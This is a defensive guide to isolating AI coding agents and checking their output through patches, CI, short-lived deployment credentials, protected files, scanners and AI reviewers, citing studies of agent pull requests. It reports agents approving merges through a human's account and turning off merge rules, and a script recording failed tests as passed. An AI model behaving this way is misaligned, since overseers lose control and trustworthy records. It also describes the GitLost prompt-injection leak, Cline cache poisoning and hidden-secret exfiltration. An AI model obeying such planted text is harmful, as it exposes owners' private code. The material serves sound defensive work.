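An agent without a deployment credential can still deploy if the owner includes the deployment workflow in the list of workflows the agent may start. GitHub's sample configuration for a workflow that agents can start offers a choice between "staging" (a rehearsal copy of the live system) and "production". It is safer to leave the deployment workflow off the list, or to require a reviewer whenever the target is production.

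Before enabling real changes, the owner can run the system in staged mode, which previews the agent's actions without carrying them out. After a week of previews, the owner can usually tell whether the limits are too tight or too loose.

### A bug fix, from the server to the website

The same separation works without GitHub Agentic Workflows. Suppose a small web shop's search page crashes whenever someone searches for O'Brien, because of the apostrophe. The developer puts the code and some fake customer records on a disposable server and asks an agent to fix the bug. The agent writes a test that reproduces the crash, then revises the search code until all the tests pass.

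The developer collects the changes in `result.patch`, as in the earlier example, and reads them on the laptop. The patch should contain a small change to the search code and a new test, so a change to the payment code would need an explanation.

**Pull request.** The developer applies the patch to a new branch. `START_COMMIT` is the version that the agent received.

```
git switch -c fix-search START_COMMIT
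git apply --index result.patch
git -c core.hooksPath=/dev/null commit -m "Fix search for apostrophes"
git -c core.hooksPath=/dev/null push -u origin fix-search
gh pr create --fill
```

Applying a patch does not run the code in it, but committing the patch might. Many projects keep *hooks*, scripts that Git runs automatically at certain moments, in the same repository as the code. If the agent had altered a hook, an ordinary commit could run it on the laptop. The `core.hooksPath` setting switches the hooks off for those two commands.

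**Tests on a clean machine.** The pull request starts this workflow on a temporary VM at GitHub:

```yaml
on: pull_request
permissions:
  contents: read
jobs:
  test:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@COMMIT
        with:
          persist-credentials: false
      - run: pip install -r requirements.txt
      - run: python -m pytest
```

The new machine starts fresh, so any fix that works only on the agent's own server will fail there. The tests run the agent's code, so this workflow uses no secrets and has read-only access to the repository.

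Workflows started by a different trigger, `pull_request_target`, run with write permission and access to secrets. If such a workflow downloads and runs the proposed code, the code can steal the secrets. GitHub calls this mistake a "pwn request". From 2 December 2026, GitHub blocks the trigger in public repositories unless a policy explicitly allows it.

The safer trigger also carries a risk when a pull request comes from a branch in the same repository, because GitHub then uses that branch's version of the test workflow. A patch that edits the workflow could therefore expose the repository's secrets as soon as the developer opens the pull request. The developer should check for changes under `.github` before pushing, and keep the deployment credential where ordinary test jobs can't access it.

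Teams that use GitHub Agentic Workflows need to check that tests run on the pull requests it creates. By default, these pull requests do not start the tests, so one may show no failures only because no tests ran. The owner has to provide an extra token to change this.

A colleague reviews the change and approves it. GitHub doesn't let people approve their own pull requests, but a sole developer can still reread each change after the tests finish. GitHub can also block a merge if the tests run less than a chosen share of the code. That would catch an agent that made the tests pass by deleting most of them, but not one that replaced a useful test with an empty one.

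The developer merges the pull request into the main branch. The branch's rules should cancel an approval if anyone adds code after it. Otherwise the colleague could approve a harmless version and the developer could merge a different one.

**Deployment.** The merge starts another workflow, which puts the new version on the live website:

```yaml
on:
  push:
    branches: [main]
permissions:
  contents: read
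  id-token: write
jobs:
  deploy:
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    environment: production
    steps:
      - uses: actions/checkout@COMMIT
      - run: ./get-temporary-credential
      - run: ./deploy-website
```

The last two lines are placeholders for the commands the hosting company requires. The job downloads the merged code from GitHub and takes nothing from the agent's server.

There is also no permanent deployment key to steal. The `id-token` permission lets the job request a GitHub-signed statement of its identity, including the repository and the environment (here `production`). The hosting company checks the signature and returns a credential that expires after, say, an hour. Podala Narasimha recommends the same approach for agents and tools that need cloud access, partly because the provider's records then show which program did what.

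The hosting company's rule has to specify GitHub's `production` environment as well as the repository. If it specifies only the repository, a workflow on any branch, even an unreviewed one, might be able to obtain the credential. The environment should also accept jobs only from the main branch.

After the deployment, the job searches for O'Brien on the live website. If the page fails, the job rolls back to the previous version, which can be quick if the hosting company keeps the last few versions ready to run. The developer then removes the change from the main branch so that the next deployment doesn't bring the bug back. The developer also gives the agent the error message, so the agent doesn't need to log in to the website to read it.

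| Step | Who acts | Permission used | What the agent can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Agent | Control of its own server, and a model key with a spending limit | Change anything on that server |
| Pull request | Developer | Write access to the repository | Nothing |
| Tests | Temporary VM at GitHub | Read access to the repository | Its code runs, without secrets |
| Review | Colleague | Permission to approve | Nothing |
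| Merge | Developer | Permission to merge into the main branch | Nothing |
| Deployment | Deployment job | Short-lived credential for the website | Nothing directly, but its code goes live |
| Rollback | Deployment job or developer | Short-lived credential for the website | Nothing |

Fixing an apostrophe this way takes many steps, but most of them are automatic after the first time. The developer reads a short patch and runs five commands, and the colleague reads the same patch. Many software teams already work this way with human colleagues, so using an agent adds little except the disposable server at the beginning.

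### Database migrations

The shop can return to an older version of its code in seconds, but that won't restore deleted data. A *migration*, a script that changes a database's structure, therefore needs more care than the search fix.

Suppose the shop wants to split each customer's name into a first name and a last name. The agent can write the migration and test it on invented customers. A separate job then runs it on a recent copy of the real database, which the agent cannot reach, and reports how long it took and whether the number of customers is unchanged. The time matters because customers might be unable to place orders while the migration runs. A migration that takes one second for 10,000 customers would take about 67 minutes for 40 million at the same speed.

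If the rehearsal goes well, the deployment process makes a backup and runs the migration on the live database. It should use an account reserved for migrations, because the website's everyday account needs to read and write orders but not to delete whole tables.

The team can make the change reversible by dividing it into three pull requests. The first adds the two new columns and leaves the old one alone. The second makes the website use the new columns while keeping the old one up to date. The third deletes the old column, and is merged only after a few weeks without trouble. Until then, the team can go back to the old code without losing any names. An agent asked to "split the name column" may well write all of this as one script that ends by deleting the original, so the reviewer should look for deletions first.

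### Infrastructure

Many companies describe their servers, networks and databases in configuration files, and use a program such as Terraform to create or change them. Terraform can first calculate a *plan*, a list of everything it would create, change or destroy, and carry it out later:

```
terraform plan -out=change.tfplan
terraform apply change.tfplan
```

The agent edits the configuration files and opens a pull request. A job with read-only access to the cloud account runs `terraform plan`, and a person reads the plan. After approval, another job with write access runs `terraform apply`, which carries out the saved plan or fails if another change has made it out of date. The person therefore approves the actual list of changes.

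It is better for the agent to write the Terraform configuration and a separate job to produce the plan, because planning requires reading Terraform's record of the existing systems, which may contain passwords in plain text. A configuration can also run programs during planning, so the job's credential should be read-only, and the team should check the configuration for such programs before the job starts.

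A reviewer can easily overlook one line that destroys a database in a plan with 200 harmless ones. An automatic rule can reject any plan that deletes a database or a backup, and require a second person to override the rejection.

Podala Narasimha proposes a similar rule for Kubernetes, a system for running large numbers of containers. Kubernetes' ordinary permissions can let an agent change how many copies of a program run, but it takes an additional policy to stop the agent from choosing zero, which would switch the program off. In his example, the policy also blocks agents from deleting programs and returns an error message with instructions to open a pull request instead. Kubernetes itself enforces the policy, so the policy would still apply if an agent got hold of its own token and bypassed the usual tools. The paper presents a design without measurements, so it gives no evidence of how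 often such a policy would stop a real accident.

### Documents and messages

Documents can follow the same path as code. In one of GitHub's examples, a workflow in an engineering repository documents new features by opening a draft pull request in a separate repository. The pull request targets the branch for the next version, so the published documentation doesn't change until somebody merges the request.

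With office documents, the original stays read-only and the agent saves its version in another folder. A person compares the two and replaces the original. A word processor's compare feature is much more reliable than checking by eye, especially in a contract where the agent may have changed a single number.

Messages are harder to take back, so the agent should only write drafts. A person can send each one, or a separate program can send them within fixed limits, such as at most ten a day and only to existing customers. GitHub uses this arrangement for the task trackers Jira and Linear. The write job makes the requested changes using a login that the agent never sees.

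### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

Large companies do not always keep agents this far from live systems. On 8 May, OpenAI (2026) described how its own staff use Codex. The arrangement relies more on a sandbox and approvals than on a separate disposable machine. Administrators set the main limits, which employees cannot override. Codex can change files only in approved folders. It can contact expected addresses, such as OpenAI's own, but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. The published example blocks pastebin.com, a site where anyone can post text.

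When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a second agent reviews the request. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has given sufficient authorisation. Codex's logins are in the operating system's protected store instead of an ordinary file. OpenAI records prompts, approvals, blocked connections and the results of commands. If its security software raises an alarm, another AI agent uses these records to work out what the user had asked for, and passes its analysis to the security team.

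Some commands run outside the sandbox without approval. In OpenAI's published examples, Codex may list and view pull requests and inspect programs on Kubernetes, including their logs. An agent can use these commands to investigate a fault in a running system, but not to restart or delete anything. This also saves the engineer from copying logs back and forth.

Read access also has risks. The example rule permits any command that starts with `kubectl get`, including those that display stored passwords if the user's account is allowed to see them. Logs may contain customers' data, or text that an attacker wrote for an agent to read. A company that copies these rules should give the agent a separate Kubernetes account that cannot read secrets, as Podala Narasimha advises. An agent on a disposable server does not need such an account, because a person or script can send it the relevant log lines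 without the customers' details.

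## Can harmful code or leaked data leave with the agent's work?

A developer who deletes the agent's server usually keeps the code the agent wrote on it. If a web page or bug report misled the agent, that code may be harmful wherever it later runs. Willison's talk *Living dangerously with Claude* recommended sandboxes for agents that run without permission prompts. In an October 2025 discussion of the talk on the technology forum Hacker News, a user called matthewdgreen objected that a sandbox only adds a step to the attack, because people will publish the code or run it on a machine with network access. A hijacked agent could also hide a stolen secret in the code, and the attacker could collect it once the code was public.

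Another user, tptacek, answered that developers review strangers' pull requests all the time, and that nobody should merge code they don't understand. But matthewdgreen doubted that any reviewer could find a well-hidden secret, especially at 7,000 lines a day. Willison said the three projects in his talk carried almost no risk. One ran in a container he threw away, one runs inside a browser's sandbox, and he had reviewed the code of the third, which runs on a machine he keeps. He accepted, though, that a secret could leak through text that a website publishes.

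Keeping private data out of the environment prevents the agent from leaking it, as matthewdgreen acknowledged. An agent can't hide a password in its code if it never had one. This precaution doesn't stop harmful code, so the output still has to be checked.

### Files that run after the transfer

Files that the agent changed can do harm well before the finished program goes live, because a developer may execute them when opening the project on a laptop, installing its libraries or running its tests.

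| What the agent changes | When it takes effect | Does Anthropic's sandbox runtime block the change by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | When somebody runs the program | No |
| List of libraries | When somebody installs the project | No |
| Build and test scripts | When somebody builds or tests the project | No |
| Editor settings | In some editors, when somebody opens the project | The documentation does not name them |
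| Git hooks | At a commit or another Git operation | Yes |
| Shell startup files | When somebody opens a terminal | Yes |
| Add-on tools and custom commands for Claude Code | When somebody next starts Claude Code in the project | Yes |

Anthropic's runtime protects `.git/hooks`, the project's Git configuration, `.mcp.json` (which lists add-on tools) and the folders for Claude Code's custom commands and agents. It has to leave the files in the first three rows of the table writable, because changing them is usually the agent's job. An owner whose editor runs tasks from project settings can add the settings folder to the blocked paths, which override any write permission.

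Claude Code also needs to write to its own configuration folder, where some files can define hooks, permission rules or tools. Anthropic tells owners to block those files separately, because a sandboxed session could otherwise leave something that runs outside the sandbox the next time Claude Code starts. After an unattended run, Anthropic advises owners to review every path they left writable and, on Linux, anything the session created, which the runtime may not have protected.

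These files are a risk even without an attacker. A commenter on Hacker News pointed out that an agent might add a Git hook as an improvement, and any mistake in the hook would run on the developer's machine at the next commit. The same commenter noted that a Vagrantfile runs on the host, so the file that defines a VM should be outside every folder the agent can change.

The method of transfer decides which of these files come along. A shared folder hands over everything at once, including hidden files that many people never look at. The patch in the rented-server example leaves behind the server's shell startup files and anything in `.git/hooks`, but it can still carry build scripts, editor settings and hooks that the project stores among its ordinary files. Two commands list what a patch would change without applying it:

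```
git apply --numstat result.patch
git apply --summary result.patch
```

`--numstat` lists every changed file with the number of lines added and removed. `--summary` lists files that are new, deleted or renamed, and files whose permissions have changed, such as a text file that has become executable. A developer who asked for a fix to the search page and sees a new executable file should find out why it is there before doing anything else with the patch.

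### Leaks through permitted outputs

An agent with no network access still produces code, commit messages, pull request descriptions and comments, and any of these can carry data to whoever reads them. An egress allowlist does not prevent this because the owner wants this output to leave.

In July 2026, the security company Noma disclosed that a stranger's post in a public repository could lead an agent in GitHub Agentic Workflows to reveal the contents of private repositories, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

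An agent that replies to strangers in public should not be able to read private repositories. Each permission is reasonable on its own, but together with reading text from strangers they complete the lethal trifecta, and the agent could leak private data in a public reply. GitHub's checks on requested outputs may catch a key or a suspicious link, but confidential code is harder to catch because it looks much like public code.

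Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) blames the workflow's configuration, while The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports the researchers' view that no change to GitHub's code can fix the flaw. In either case, the owner has to separate the permissions. One agent could read private code and report only to staff, while another answers the public and can see only public files. If a public answer needs private information, a person should write it.

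Data can also leave in files that nobody meant to hand over. The makers of Cline, a coding agent, used an AI workflow to sort bug reports. According to Willison, that workflow could write to a cache that a separate job used when publishing new releases, and an attacker used this to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. The attacker's only addition was code that installed OpenClaw, and Cline's makers withdrew the version. They had received a warning beforehand but had not acted on it promptly. A job that holds release credentials should therefore ignore any cache that an agent's job can write to.

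In a well-built disposable environment, the only secret left to leak may be the key the agent uses to access the model. The developer can search the patch for that key, but the search will find only a plain copy, not a disguised one. Revoking the key before publishing the code is more reliable, because any hidden copy will no longer work.

### How often agents' changes contain flaws

Most flaws in agents' code are probably ordinary mistakes, and on some measures agents make fewer of them than people do. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared 33,596 pull requests from five coding agents with 4,027 from people, all in public GitHub projects between December 2024 and July 2025. A search of 8,933 of these pull requests for risky patterns, such as a password written into the code, found at least one in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's.

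The agents differed from one another more than they differed from people. Within 90 days of a merge, projects reversed 6.1% of Codex's changes, 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of Devin's. Claude Code had the highest rate of risky patterns, 9.5%, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people. People may also have given agents easier tasks, and newer models have since replaced all those in the study.

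Changes that concern security seem to be riskier. In *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) picked out 675 pull requests about security from the same 33,596 made by agents. They ran Semgrep, an automated scanner, on each project before and after the change. Of the 675 changes, 104 (15.4%) added at least one new warning.

Reviewers' decisions in that study were almost unrelated to the warnings. Across the five agents, about 51 of 354 merged pull requests (14%) had added a warning, compared with about 29 of 219 rejected ones (13%). Projects often rejected a pull request because it was inactive or lacked tests. Some of the warnings were probably false alarms, but if reviewers had been finding many of the real flaws, a noticeably larger share of the rejected pull requests should have added warnings.

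A more reassuring result comes from *The Quiet Contributions* (2026), which covers agents' pull requests that drew no discussion, whether projects accepted or rejected them. Of these, 98.5% made no net difference to the number of vulnerabilities in the project. (A change that fixes one flaw and adds another also counts as making no difference.)

### Human review

A person who knows what a change is for can notice problems that no scanner looks for, such as a discount that customers can apply twice. But often no person reviews the change. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of agents' pull requests, and 59% of the reviewed ones had only AI reviewers.

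This is not unique to agents. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and humans, people reviewed about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. Whoever ran the agent may also have read the code without leaving a record. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) manually inspected 364 merged pull requests from agents and found no visible feedback or correction in 288 of them. Some of those may not have been reviewed at all. People had given feedback or edited the code in 29 of 49 merged pull requests from Copilot, but in only one of 167 from Codex.

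*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners, and 61% said they require more evidence for an AI-written change than for a human-written one. If some doubt remained, 44% would block the AI's change, but only 19% would block a person's. Yet of the 116 developers in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, and 99% had at least once accepted such code and later found a subtle bug.

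Suspicion of AI is not much of a safeguard either. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) describes an experiment in which 111 students and 14 professionals chose between patches. Participants dropped the patch they had chosen once they learned that an AI had written it, whether or not it was the better one. Rahman and colleagues summarise a different experiment with 385 developers, in which labelling code as AI-written made no clear difference, but developers accepted more wrong changes when the code was complex. Asking the agent for small, simple changes should therefore help more than labelling its work as AI-written.

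Telling reviewers what to look for also helps. *SeRe* (2026) cites research in which reviewers often noticed when programs failed to release memory or other resources, but missed flaws that let an attacker's input run as a database command or as a script in another visitor's browser. A short list of such flaws is easy to keep next to the pull request.

Even a recorded approval may not mean that a person read the change. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. From 3 October, its rules required someone other than the author to approve every change to the main branch. In 71 of the next 263 merges (27%), the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's GitHub account. Manji had made some of those decisions personally and left others to the agent, but had kept no record of which. An agent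 on a disposable server that has only a model key can't approve anything, which is a good reason to give it no other credentials.

Both engineers at the startup said their reviews mattered when they tested a change against something outside it. For the web shop's search page, a reviewer might try ten real surnames with unusual punctuation instead of reading the new code a third time.

### Automated scanning

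A scanner such as Semgrep or CodeQL checks code against a catalogue of known mistakes. It applies the same checks every time and would have flagged the 51 merged changes that human reviewers let through, so it makes sense to run one on every change.

A clean scan is much weaker evidence than a warning. *Broken by Default* (2026) tested CodeQL on 90 pieces of AI-written code with mathematically proven flaws, and CodeQL flagged none of them. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (2026) concludes that relying on a single scanner would have given a misleading picture of the applications it tested. Running several scanners finds more flaws, but in a study that *SeRe* cites, 76% of the resulting warnings were irrelevant. Developers who see that many false alarms may well dismiss real warnings too.

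### A second model as reviewer

When researchers asked the models in *Broken by Default* to review their own flawed code, the models recognised the flaw in 70 of 89 cases, a much better result than CodeQL's. The models seem to have made these mistakes despite having the knowledge to recognise them, so a separate review can help even if the same model does it.

AI review has also improved quickly. In September 2025, Amro and Alalfi (2025), in *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, reported that Copilot frequently missed critical vulnerabilities and mostly commented on style and spelling. A year later, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, gave eight models 265 real changes that had accidentally introduced vulnerabilities into Firefox, OpenSSL and other widely used software. A model got credit only if it explained the actual cause.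 Some of the results were:

| Reviewer | Flaws found | Estimated cost per review | Minutes per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 78.1% | $3.20 | 12.6 |
| GPT-6 sol | 76.2% | $0.60 | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | $0.44 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6 luna | 55.5% | $0.02 | 2.7 |
| MiniMax M3 | 32.5% | $3.33 | 11.5 |
| All eight models together | 91.3% | about $14 | |

The top three models in the table are too close to rank, so the cheapest is a sensible choice. The benchmark consists of 265 flaws that projects merged and discovered later, so human reviewers had let all of them through. The results show that models catch many flaws people miss, but not that they review better than people.

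Models tend to miss the same flaws, which limits the benefit of using more of them. In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in the right file but explained it wrongly. A developer who trusted such a report might fix something harmless and leave the real flaw in place.

The benchmark does not measure false alarms, which can be a burden. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) looked at 98 pull requests that were reviewed only by AI tools and then closed without being merged. In 60% of them, at most 30% of the tools' feedback was useful.

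*CyberDual* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that three AI reviewers caught 85–91% of 1,088 deliberately planted flaws. That is impressive for a check that costs about a dollar, but it is not enough on its own because a persistent attacker can try again. The reviewer should run outside the agent's environment, with instructions the agent cannot edit.

### Tests on a clean machine

Running the tests on a new machine exposes fixes that depend on the agent's own server. It also gives the reviewer a result that the agent could not simply have made up.

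Tests are much weaker against harmful code, which can behave normally while they run. The agent may also have written the tests, with the same misunderstanding as in the code, so it is better if some come from elsewhere. The web shop's owner could keep a dozen tests in a separate repository that the agent cannot change, and run them on every pull request. The tests could cover logging in, paying and cancelling an order. They would immediately catch a change that broke the checkout, but not a subtle vulnerability.

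### Dependency checks

Adding one library can bring in more code than the agent wrote. In the discussion of Willison's talk, one participant wondered whether 14,000 lines of code from a model were any more likely to contain an attack than 14,000 lines of library code. Attackers do target libraries, but many people use and inspect them, while perhaps only one developer looks at the agent's code.

An automatic check can compare each library with a database of known vulnerabilities. This would catch the outdated package that Gadgil and colleagues tried to make agents install with a planted instruction. It would miss a malicious library published yesterday, or one whose name differs by a letter from the library the agent meant. Some installers can refuse releases younger than a chosen number of days, which gives others time to discover malicious ones.

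The simplest rule is that a person approves every new library. Most bug fixes don't need one, so such requests should be rare enough for a person to spend a few minutes on each. The reviewer should also check the lock file for any other libraries that the new one adds.

### Limits on which files may change

A short script can reject any patch that changes hooks, editor settings, automated workflows or agent instructions, as GitHub Agentic Workflows does for its list of protected files. Because the script checks file names and doesn't rely on anyone's judgement, hidden instructions in a web page cannot cause it to make an exception.

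The script should run on the developer's side, from a copy that the agent cannot edit. A list of permitted files is stricter than a list of forbidden ones, and it suits narrow jobs. An agent that corrects the documentation needs to change only the `docs` folder, so the script can reject everything else. (If the website builds its pages from that folder, somebody should check that the documents cannot contain scripts.)

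These limits protect the developer's machine and the release process quite well. They don't protect against flaws in the files the agent is supposed to change, so a reviewer has to find those.

### More code than people can read

A reviewer reading 500 lines an hour would need 14 hours for 7,000 lines, so one busy agent can already write more in a day than a person can read. Large companies are far beyond that point. Manji cites a figure from Anthropic of over 30,000 merged changes a day. Spending ten minutes on each would take 5,000 hours a day, the full working time of 625 people. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges.

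Many changes will therefore be accepted without a person reading them properly, even if the rules require it. It would be better to decide openly which changes can skip that review, and to require evidence that the remaining checks work.

The most useful evidence would come from deliberately planting flaws and counting how many get through. Pistillo and colleagues propose such tests for AI companies, noting that the US Transportation Security Administration already projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport X-ray screens to see how often its staff notice them. Researchers have tested AI companies' automated monitors this way, but nobody has published a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

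A small team could reintroduce 60 bugs it has already fixed, one at a time, in a copy of the repository that never goes live. If the checks caught all 60, the team could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of bugs like these. For the same confidence that the miss rate is below 1%, the checks would have to catch about 300 in a row. The result applies only to the kinds of bugs tested, and the team should repeat the test whenever it changes the reviewing model.

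The team also needs to know that the checks ran. Manji recalculated this from GitHub's records, looking for an approval and a passed test that both came before each merge and applied to the exact version merged. This uncovered a script that had recorded failed tests as passed, and merges for which agents had turned off the rule. When no person reviews a merge, an independent AI review could replace the approval. The agent must not have credentials that can change the rules, the reviewer's settings or the records.

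The permitted changes should be easy to reverse. Spelling corrections and small layout changes are reasonable candidates once the checks have passed such a test. Changes to payments, logins, libraries, workflows or the database should wait for a person, because one missed mistake there could outweigh years of saved reviewing time. A person should also read a random sample of the automatic merges. Reading 5% of them would probably reveal a mistake that the agent makes every week, but would have only a 5% chance of catching one that it makes once.

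Someone may discover a harmful change months after the server it was written on has been deleted. Manji could work out what the agents had done because their session transcripts still existed, but Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, and deleting a server removes any stored on it. The owner should copy the transcript to a place no agent will read before deleting the server, and write the session's name in the commit message. The team can then trace a harmful change to its session, see what the agent had been reading, and check everything else it wrote that day.
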